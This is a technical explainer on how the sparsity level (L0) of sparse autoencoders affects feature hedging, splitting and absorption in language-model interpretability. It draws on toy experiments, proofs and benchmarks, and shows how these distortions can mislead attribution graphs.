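An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained one with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it limits only the average L0 over a batch. They started this SAE at the correct solution to rule out a bad starting point as the cause of a bad result, but training still moved it away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each took on a share of feature 0, but not of each other. This share was negative when the correlations were negative, and there was no mixing without correlation. The mixing grew as the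 L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

Most pairs of topics rarely appear together in text, so negative shares could be common in real dictionaries. The paper gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative share of the Harry Potter feature.

A mixed latent can produce a circuit edge that the model does not have. Suppose the decoder direction of the "Texas" latent from the Dallas example has a 0.3 component of American football. At an activation of 4.0, the latent writes 1.2 units of football into the residual stream, even on a prompt unrelated to sport. A later latent that reads the football direction with a weight of 1 then receives an edge of 1.2 from "Texas". The error node contributes −1.2, which corrects the total, but the graph still shows "Texas" activating the football latent.

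### Why the wrong directions reconstruct better

A larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. SAEs trained on it at an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

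To find out why training at an L0 of 5 leads to mixtures, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a dictionary from the 50 true directions and gave it the same L0. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary. An average input contains 11 features, so a correct dictionary with 5 active latents has to leave out about 6 of them. A mixed latent adds its own feature and a little of the features that usually occur with it. These additions are sometimes wrong, but they lower the squared error on average.

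Their appendix gives an example with two features and at most one active latent. Feature 1 is present alone in 40% of inputs, both features are present in another 40%, and neither is present in the remaining 20%. Each feature has size 1 when present.

| Direction of latent 1 | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both features | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Feature 1 and feature 2, mixed 60:40 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

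The correct latent reconstructs half of the non-empty inputs perfectly and misses feature 2 completely on the other half. The mixed latent makes a small error on all of them. Squaring gives one large error more weight than two small ones, so the mixed latent has the lower loss.

In an even better dictionary for this case, latent 1 points along feature 1 and latent 2 points along the sum of both features. One active latent then reconstructs every input perfectly, although neither latent represents feature 2 by itself.

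Feature hedging is the mixing of correlated features into one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) described it earlier in dictionaries with too few latents. In one test, a single latent had to represent a general feature and a more specific one that occurs only with it. The loss had a single minimum, where the latent's direction lay between the general feature and the sum of the two features. A stronger L1 penalty did not remove hedging between negatively correlated features, because a negative share of another feature in a latent's encoder does not make the latent active more often. A low L0 has a similar effect even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature, because too few latents can be active together.

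### What the theorems prove

The general theorem in *Sparse but Wrong* starts from a TopK dictionary in which every latent matches a true feature. It then tilts latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. The effect depends on the input:

- **Feature $j$ is present, but its latent misses the top $k$.** If latent $i$ is active, the tilt recovers some of the missing feature. The error is $(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the sizes of the two features.
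- **Feature $j$ is absent, or its own latent is active.** The tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

For a small tilt, $\varepsilon^2$ is negligible and only the gain remains. Writing $A$ for the inputs where latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present but left out, the slope of the expected loss is

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0$$

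The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and training moves away from it regardless of the starting point. The proof assumes perpendicular features, an encoder that is the transpose of the decoder, and no bias terms.

The condition holds whenever some input contains more than $k$ features. With ordinary TopK, this happens even when $k$ equals the true L0, because the true L0 is an average and many inputs have more features than that. So the theorem implies some pressure to mix features whenever $k$ is below the largest number of features on any input. BatchTopK mostly avoids this problem because it can use more latents on inputs with more features. The toy experiments used BatchTopK, so their success at the true L0 may not carry over to TopK dictionaries.

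The sign of the mixing predicted by the theorem also differs from the experiments. The theorem's slope is negative for every pair of features that ever occur together, which implies a positive share even when the features are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The trained SAEs had no mixing in the uncorrelated case and a negative share in the negatively correlated one, probably because they had bias terms. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input, so a latent only needs to correct for deviations from that average, and correlation is calculated from such deviations. The experiments are therefore the better guide to what the mixtures look like, though the proof explains why a low L0 leads to mixing.

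### Why tradeoff plots would reject a correct dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted reconstruction error against L0 for their trained SAEs and for the dictionary of true features. The trained SAEs had lower error at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1 or 2, where their latents bore little resemblance to the true features. A training method that always found the true features would therefore rank below existing methods on a sparsity-reconstruction plot at low L0.

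Tradeoff curves are still valid measures of approximation. They are least reliable as a guide to the latents at very low L0, where hedging lowers the error most.

### Starting too dense and starting too sparse

In another experiment on the 50-feature data, the L0 moved linearly to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 training steps and stayed there for the last 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the mixtures learned at a low L0 are a local minimum, because training has optimised them to outperform the correct directions. A high L0 creates no such optimisation pressure, so the SAE can still find the correct directions when the L0 comes down.

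A dictionary that stays too dense can do much worse than the SAE with an L0 of 18, which kept many correct latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested SAEs on 32 features packed into 8 dimensions. Each feature was present in 5% of inputs, so an input contained about 1.6 features on average, and every SAE tested had a higher L0 than that. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

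| Training method | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, strong penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| L1, medium penalty | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, weak penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The TopK dictionary had by far the lowest error but recovered the fewest features. These SAEs had 128 latents for 32 features, whereas the 50-feature experiment had one latent per feature. The spare latents probably made it easier to reconstruct the data with arbitrary combinations of directions. Language model dictionaries are also wide, so a high L0 may do more harm in them than the 50-feature experiment suggests.

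### Detecting mixtures in a real model

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers need an indirect sign of mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average similarity between decoder directions:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(W_{dec,i}, W_{dec,j})\right|$$

Here $h$ is the number of latents, and the sum covers every pair. Two latents that represent perpendicular features have a cosine similarity of 0, which rises to 0.09 if both also contain a 0.3 share of the same third feature. Mixing a frequent feature into many latents therefore raises the average. On the 50-feature data, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

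They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at a range of L0s on layer 5 of Gemma-2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. As a separate check, they used a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier is trained to detect a known property of a text from only a few latents.

On both models, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rose sharply as the L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best at about that L0. Probing uses labels that are not used to train the SAE, so the agreement is good evidence that very sparse SAEs have worse latents. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100.

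The evidence that 200 is the correct L0 is weaker. $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ had a clear minimum on Llama, but on layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0s, and its lowest point was within that range, not at the bend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the bend because it matched the probing results. They say that $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one, and that it agrees imperfectly with probing at high L0s. They also tried to adjust the L0 automatically during training, which worked well on toy models but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models.

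### Too high for some latents, too low for others

The best L0 also depends on the activation function. On layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At higher L0s, the JumpReLU SAEs were much better at sparse probing.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the cause by measuring how strongly the model's activations point along each decoder direction. A pure latent should have values close to 0 on most inputs, because its feature is usually absent. A latent that mixes features overlaps with many inputs, which spreads its values out. The spread around 0 was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000. It was narrower at 750 than at 200, but a separate group of very large values also appeared at 750. They suspect that some latents became purer at 750 while others became mixtures. If so, an L0 of 750 was too low for some latents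 and too high for others.

BatchTopK applies the same cutoff to every latent, so raising the L0 lowers the cutoff for all of them. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and these thresholds varied more as the L0 rose, which would explain its better results at high L0s. In toy models, many different penalty strengths led JumpReLU SAEs to an L0 close to the true one. Setting each latent's threshold correctly may matter more than getting the average right, and two dictionaries with the same L0 can differ greatly in how well their individual thresholds are set.

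### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a different way to choose the L0. They treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and then says, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly. The best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits in total for a given accuracy. With enough data, the one-off cost of the decoder becomes negligible, which leaves the cost per token:

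$$\text{description length} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here $B$ is the number of bits per activation value and $D$ is the number of latents. Lowering the L0 means sending fewer values, but keeping the same accuracy then usually takes a wider dictionary, so each latent takes more bits to identify.

For example, a public GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 dimensions directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but naming the active latent would take 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. (The paper's figure of 13,993 comes from multiplying the two terms instead of adding them.) The SAE still has the shortest code, although it leaves about 7% of the variance unexplained, while the other two methods lose nothing.

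Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. Very sparse, wide SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and dense, narrow ones had latents for small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, with latents for pen strokes that several digits share.

The method can also reject a lower L0. For example, two features might each be present on 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and another adds a third latent for the two together. The third latent lowers the L0 because one active latent replaces two whenever both features are present. If the features are independent, the L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but the description grows from 0.94 to 0.95 bits, so the method leaves the third latent out. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, the third latent shortens the description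 to 0.69 bits, so the method includes it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that description length only compares dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it cannot choose an L0 for a fixed width. It selects a width and an L0 together for a reconstruction accuracy that the researcher sets, and a different accuracy could lead to a different L0. The shortest code also might not use the model's own features.

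### When is a sparse code unique?

Even with the right dictionary, there may be several ways to build an activation vector from a few latents. Mathematicians working on signal processing have studied this problem since long before SAEs. Their classical result uses the mutual coherence $\mu$, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. If a vector is a weighted sum of $k$ directions, no other sum of $k$ or fewer directions can produce it as long as

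$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

*Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) uses the theorem in this form. With $\mu = 0.1$, the right side is 5.5, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness only up to 5 active latents.

This is because subtracting two different codes for the same vector would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. The directions overlap too little to cancel like this whenever $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, which rearranges to the formula above.

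An overcomplete dictionary, one with more latents than dimensions, cannot make $\mu$ arbitrarily small. The Welch bound gives the lowest possible value for $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions:

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a dictionary of 32,768 latents has a $\mu$ of at least 0.020. The guarantee then covers at most 25 active latents, far below 200. Trained dictionaries are also much less evenly spread than the bound assumes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that SAEs often contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions. One such pair brings the dictionary's $\mu$ close to 1, and the guarantee then covers only one active latent.

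SAEs with more active latents can still have unique codes, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and depends entirely on the least perpendicular pair of directions in the dictionary. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, extended the result to noisy data, and recovery in their simulations was far better than the theory guaranteed. Shi and colleagues explain that a stronger condition, restricted isometry, can guarantee recovery with many more active latents. It requires every small group of directions to be nearly perpendicular, which is impractical to check for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues check only the groups that occur in the data, and prove that if these groups pass, the codes are nearly unique for that data under some further assumptions.

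They also prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. Two training runs could therefore produce identical dictionary directions but different attribution graphs.

Lowering the L0 just to satisfy the uniqueness condition would be a mistake, because the condition applies to the number of features actually present. If the model represents 200 features on a token, a dictionary limited to 25 active latents has to leave most of them out or mix them. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, but *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can reach almost zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature.

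### Does a language model have one true L0?

The idea of a true L0 depends on what *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) calls the sparsity hypothesis, that a few features are enough to approximate a typical activation. Toy models satisfy this hypothesis by design, but in a language model it is less clear what to count.

The correct L0 depends on the dictionary's width, even in a toy model. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on their 50-feature data, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. On average, about 7.6 of the 25 most frequent features are present at once, and a narrow dictionary should learn those features first. The latents were still somewhat mixed at that L0 because there were too few of them. By the same logic, the value of about 200 for Gemma is specific to dictionaries with 32,768 latents. A dictionary with a million latents could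 also represent rarer features and would probably need a higher L0.

Some features may also have no single direction. Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches. If a model represents a quantity along a curve, the number of latents needed to describe it depends on the accuracy required. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited their study to features with one direction each. The reconstruction curves for Qwen3-8B in the previous section had no bend where extra latents stopped helping, as expected if models have many weak or curved features and no sharp limit. But those curves only covered L0s of 5 to 20 per layer, so there could be a bend at a higher value.

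A range of acceptable L0s is therefore a more reasonable goal than one correct value. The sweeps are strong evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 is too low for an SAE of this width on these models, and weaker evidence against an L0 of 100. We can conclude less from them about transcoders, which most circuit research uses, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso only trained SAEs. Describing the output of one MLP layer may take fewer features than describing the whole residual stream. Transcoders should still be under pressure to mix features, since they also minimise squared error with a limited number of active latents, but mixing could become a problem at quite a different L0.

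## How do splitting and absorption change with the L0?

The mixing in the previous section happens when a dictionary leaves features out. Sparsity pressure can also distort a dictionary that includes every feature, if some features are special cases of others. This distortion is called feature absorption. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can also write the "starts with S" direction, and the general "starts with S" latent can stay inactive on that word. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent.

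### Splitting, absorption and hedging on one example

Suppose a model has one feature for tokens that start with S and another for the word "short". A dictionary could represent them in several ways:

| | Latents | Active on "short" | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | "starts with S" and "short" | Both | – |
| Splitting | "starts with capital S" and "starts with lowercase s" | The lowercase latent | Large width |
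| Absorption | "starts with S, except short" and "short, which starts with S" | Only the "short" latent | Sparsity pressure on hierarchical features |
| Hedging | "starts with S", mixed with part of "short" | The mixed latent | Too few latents, or too few active |

Splitting is often harmless, because a researcher can find both halves and treat them as one. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent's strongest examples all start with S, and a researcher can't tell from them that a word is missing.

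Absorption also depends on width, since a dictionary without a "short" latent cannot absorb the S direction into it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent.

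### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose the general feature occurs alone on 10% of tokens and with the specific feature on another 5%, and the specific feature never occurs alone. If each feature has one clean latent, the expected L0 of the pair is 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.20. With absorption, only one latent is active on each of these tokens, so the expected L0 is 0.15.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that absorption need not harm the reconstruction. They take two perpendicular features of length 1, the general $f_1$ and the specific $f_2$, and define a family of SAEs with a parameter $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

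| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Specific latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

When only $f_1$ is present, the general latent is active at 1 and the specific one is silent, so the output is $f_1$. When both are present, the general latent is active at $1-\delta$ and the specific one at 1. The output is then

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

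The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty, however, depends on the sum of the activations. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of the general feature alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both, the expected sum is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta)$$

Its slope is $-p_{11}$, so training with an L1 penalty pushes $\delta$ towards 1 if the two features ever occur together. With the numbers above, the sum falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

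The proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer as it takes on more of $f_1$. Many SAEs fix this length at 1, so the specific latent has to be more active to compensate. The sum then falls only to about 0.17, but it still falls at every step. Unlike the L1 penalty, the L0 stays at 0.20 until the general latent is completely inactive, so penalizing the L0 directly favors only full absorption.

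Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with four latents on toy data with four features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features. The SAE had as many latents as there were features, so a lack of latents cannot explain the absorption.

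Absorption can also be partial. In another toy experiment, the size of the general feature varied between inputs. An absorbing latent writes a fixed ratio of the two features, so it cannot follow this variation by itself. The general latent supplied the remainder:

| Size of general feature | Size of specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
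| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These values fit the proof with $\delta$ at about 0.78 and a decoder direction of length 1. The specific latent writes 0.78 of the general feature, and the general latent activates only for the remainder. Absorption does not require a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the SAE still learned weaker absorption, with $\delta$ at about a third.

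### When a general latent replaces the specific ones

Stronger sparsity pressure can also remove the specific latents. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens if several specific features of one family are present at once. They call this outcome absorption too, although it is the general latent that replaces the specific ones. In their model, every specific feature consists of a shared family direction plus a part of its own with size $\alpha$. If $k$ of them are present and each active latent costs $\lambda$, the choices are:

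- **One latent for each specific feature**, which costs $\lambda k$ and reconstructs the input perfectly.
- **One latent for the whole family**, which costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$.

The single family latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For two features with $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is 2. As the number of features grows, it approaches 1. When only one specific feature is present, there is no threshold, because a specific latent adds as much to the L0 as a family latent and leaves no error. The first-letter case is an example, since a token is only one word. The specific latents in this model already contain the shared direction, so they are absorbing latents as Chanin and colleagues define the term.

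On synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings where Zhang and colleagues compared the costs exactly. TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings and kept a mixture of general and specific latents in the other four. Their experiments on a real model examine the geometry of decoder directions, which is much weaker evidence about the effect of changing L0.

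### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of absorption in 2024. They used a task with a known answer, naming the first letter of a word, and prompted Gemma-2 2B with a few solved examples and then a new word such as "dog". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the first letter from the residual stream at that word. They then compared the probe with the latents of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection of SAEs for Gemma 2.

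To detect splitting, they trained classifiers on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an additional latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. (F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of correct cases on which it is active.) In one SAE, a second latent raised the score for L by about 0.08. One of the two activated on capital L and the other on lowercase l.

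Detecting absorption took several more steps:

1. Find words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly, but on which all the main latents for that letter are silent.
2. Set each active latent to zero in turn and measure how much the model's preference for the correct letter drops.
3. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has by far the largest effect and its direction overlaps with the probe's.

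The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

One SAE in layer 3, with an L0 of 59, had a good "starts with S" latent, with an F1 of 0.81. This latent did not activate on "short", but a latent for the word itself did. The "short" latent had only about a fifth of the main latent's overlap with the S direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for S. When Chanin and colleagues first subtracted the S direction from the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent had absorbed the S feature and that the model used the feature through this latent.

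Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, they found these trends:

| Measure | At a lower L0 |
|---|---|
| Latents per letter (splitting) | More |
| Absorption rate | Higher |
| Precision of the main latent | Higher |
| Recall of the main latent | Lower |
| F1 of the main latent | Best at an L0 of 25–50 in layers 0–12 and 50–100 in layers 13–25 |

Wider SAEs also had more absorption. The L0 trends are clear when averaged over all letters but much less clear for single letters. Absorption rates varied widely between letters, as did the L0 with the best F1. For rare letters such as Z, the lowest available L0 had the best F1. Absorption followed no obvious pattern across layers. The test stops working after layer 17 because attention has by then moved the letter information to a later token.

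Recall can be lower at a low L0 without absorption, because a latent's activation can fall below the cutoff without another latent replacing it. The ablation step excludes these cases from the absorption rate, but it misses absorption when the main latent is still weakly active or when several latents share the absorbed direction. Both are probably more common at a high L0, so part of the measured decline in absorption as L0 rises could come from the test itself.

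### A score that includes partial absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, replaced the absorption rate with a score that includes these cases. For each word, they calculate how much of the letter direction the main latents write and how much the other latents write:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{amount from other latents}}{\text{amount from other latents} + \text{amount from main latents}}$$

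If the main latent for S contributes 1 unit on the word "short" and the "short" latent contributes 3, the score for that word is 0.75. The 2024 test would have counted no absorption here because the main latent is still active. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2 2B, with L0s from 20 to about 1,000. Absorption again decreased as the L0 rose. They counted any positive contribution from other latents towards the absorption score, including small accidental overlaps. These overlaps should be more common when more latents are active, which would raise the score at a high L0, so the decline is unlikely to be an artefact of the 2024 test.

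Absorption also increased with width for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Results on this and other tests with labelled concepts differed substantially on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that small models represent spelling too weakly for the test to work. The evidence for the L0 trend therefore comes mostly from one model family and one kind of feature.

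The reliability of these tests is also uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six SAEBench tests by repeating them with different random seeds, following their scores through training, and applying some of them to synthetic data with known features. Two tests of how well an SAE separates concepts, SCR and TPP, did so badly that Chanin advises against using them. Most of the others could not reliably rank similar SAEs. Chanin left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than overall quality. Small differences in absorption between similar SAEs deserve caution until someone measures the noise in this score.

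### Does a higher L0 cure absorption?

A higher L0 reduces absorption. However, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and concluded that changing the L0 or the width is not enough to remove it.

The proof suggests why. With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the slope of the loss is $-\lambda p_{11}$, so a weaker penalty makes the slope gentler but never reverses it. In the four-feature toy model, a penalty coefficient of 0.00003 was enough to produce absorption.

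TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty, so absorption helps only if the dictionary can use the freed latent for something else. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK toy model with a $k$ of 2. The data contained 2.14 features per input on average, slightly more than the SAE could represent with clean latents. With full absorption, it needed only 1.90 active latents. The experiment therefore does not show whether a BatchTopK dictionary would absorb features when $k$ is at or above the true L0. In a language model, there may always be another weak feature to represent. Each extra latent lowers the error by less than the one before, so the benefit of absorption should shrink as the L0 rises, without disappearing at any particular value. This fits the gradual decline in the measurements.

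However, latents become mixtures when too many are active, as the previous section described, and precision falls at a high L0 in the first-letter results. A "starts with S" latent without gaps is less useful if it also activates on words that start with other letters. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between their tests, although those tests include SCR and TPP.

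The best L0 by first-letter F1 score is lower than the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for layer 5 of the same model. The SAEs, tasks and scoring methods differed. The F1 score counts any activation of a latent as a positive answer, so weak activations on the wrong words lower the score as much as strong ones, whereas a trained classifier can learn to ignore them. The best L0 for reading a latent as a yes-or-no label may therefore be lower than the best L0 for using its activation values.

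### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by changing the loss. Bussmann and colleagues order the latents and divide them into nested groups, like Russian dolls. On Gemma-2 2B, the groups contained the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Each group has to reconstruct the whole input without help from later latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{m}\|_2^2$$

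where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes. (The full loss also includes a term for dead latents.)

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is in a later one. If the general latent does not fire on "short", the smallest group misses the S direction on that word. In the notation of the proof, this adds an error of $p_{11}\delta^2$, while the L1 penalty falls by $\lambda p_{11}\delta$, so the loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. A penalty of 0.1 would then give a $\delta$ of only 0.05, whereas without the nested loss any positive penalty pushes $\delta$ to 1. This protection depends on the order of the latents, because a group that contains both can reconstruct "short" perfectly with absorption.

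Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with the same L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The difference in absorption is far too large to dismiss as noise and much larger than the loss in reconstruction. At higher L0s, the two types had about the same effect on the model's next-token predictions. Some loss in reconstruction is expected at equal L0, because keeping the general latent active leaves fewer active latents for everything else. In the example, it raises the expected L0 for the same two features by a third, from 0.15 to 0.20.

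Matryoshka SAEs also did better on SCR and TPP, but those results are weak evidence after Chanin's audit. Karvonen and colleagues found that the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappeared at L0s above 200 across the tests they ran. The design therefore helps most at the low L0s where absorption is worst.

Training took about 50% longer with five groups. The number of groups and their weights also affect the balance between absorption and reconstruction. With three groups, the model's predictions changed less but absorption was higher. With ten groups, absorption was slightly lower, but the model's predictions were worse and the latents were harder to describe. Giving the small groups less weight also improved predictions but increased absorption.

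Another drawback is hedging, because the smallest group is effectively a narrow SAE. If it has room only for the general latent, hedging adds a positive share of the specific feature to that latent. Absorption does the opposite, adding a negative share of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder. *Feature Hedging* reweighted the nested losses to cancel one effect against the other. On Gemma-2 2B, a compound multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results on splitting and sparse probing than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE. It also improved TPP, though this is weaker evidence.

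*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a nested loss keeps early latents general but does not guarantee that the same ones reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

### Tree SAEs

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the activations as well. It assigns specific latents to a more general parent latent and lets a specific latent activate only when its parent is active. If "short" has "starts with S" as its parent, "starts with S" must be active whenever "short" is, which rules out full absorption for that pair. Partial absorption is still possible because any nonzero activation of the parent is enough, but a nested loss like that of the Matryoshka SAE discourages it.

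The training process also has to learn the tree. At regular intervals, it moves dead latents to parents that are often active or reconstruct poorly. Cao and colleagues found that activation patterns alone don't reliably show which latents belong together. For example, a latent for expressions of time was always weakly active when one for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active, though their meanings were unrelated. They therefore also check whether the parent's decoder direction helps reconstruct the specific concept.

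One study trained Tree, Matryoshka and TopK SAEs with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small, at L0s from 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar levels of splitting and absorption, and both did better than TopK SAEs throughout this range. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations more accurately than both other types, so keeping general latents active does not always make reconstruction worse.

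Matching Pursuit SAEs, another design meant to capture hierarchies, had the best reconstruction in the comparison but more splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs. The main drawback of the Tree SAE is its high number of dead latents, because a child latent gets little training when its parent is rarely active. Some parent-child pairs in its tree are also unrelated in meaning, so a researcher cannot assume that the learned hierarchy matches the model's own without checking it.

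## What do splitting and absorption do to a circuit?

Absorption can leave the reconstruction unchanged, so an attribution graph from an absorbing dictionary can score as well as one from a dictionary without absorption. But the two graphs assign the influence to different latents, so a researcher would explain the behaviour differently depending on which graph they used.

### One word in two dictionaries

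Suppose a model completes "elephant has the first letter:" with "E". At the word "elephant", it uses two features, one for words that start with E and one for elephants. A later latent, "say E", reads the E direction with a weight of 0.5. Suppose also that two dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations equally well. The first has a separate latent for each feature. In the second, the "elephant" latent has absorbed the E direction, so each unit of its activation also writes 0.8 units of E.

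| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of "starts with E" | 4.0 | 0 |
| Activation of "elephant" | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Amount of E written | 4.0, by "starts with E" | 5.0 × 0.8 = 4.0, by "elephant" |
| Edge from "starts with E" to "say E" | 2.0 | No node |
| Edge from "elephant" to "say E" | 0 | 2.0 |

"Say E" receives 2.0 in both cases. Attribution graphs contain only active latents, so "starts with E" is missing from the second graph, and its edge comes from the "elephant" latent instead. The error nodes do not grow, so the replacement score does not fall.

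A reader of the first graph would conclude that the model identifies the word's first letter and then names it, which should also work for "eagle". A reader of the second would conclude that the model has memorised how "elephant" begins. If the general latent is active on "eagle", a researcher who compares the two words might even conclude that the model uses a rule for one and memory for the other, although in this example the difference comes only from the dictionary.

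Partial absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues often observed, can be just as misleading. If "starts with E" is active at 1.0 and "elephant" contributes the other 3.0 units, their edges are 0.5 and 1.5. The graph then seems to show a rule and a memorised shortcut working in parallel, and heavy pruning could remove the rule.

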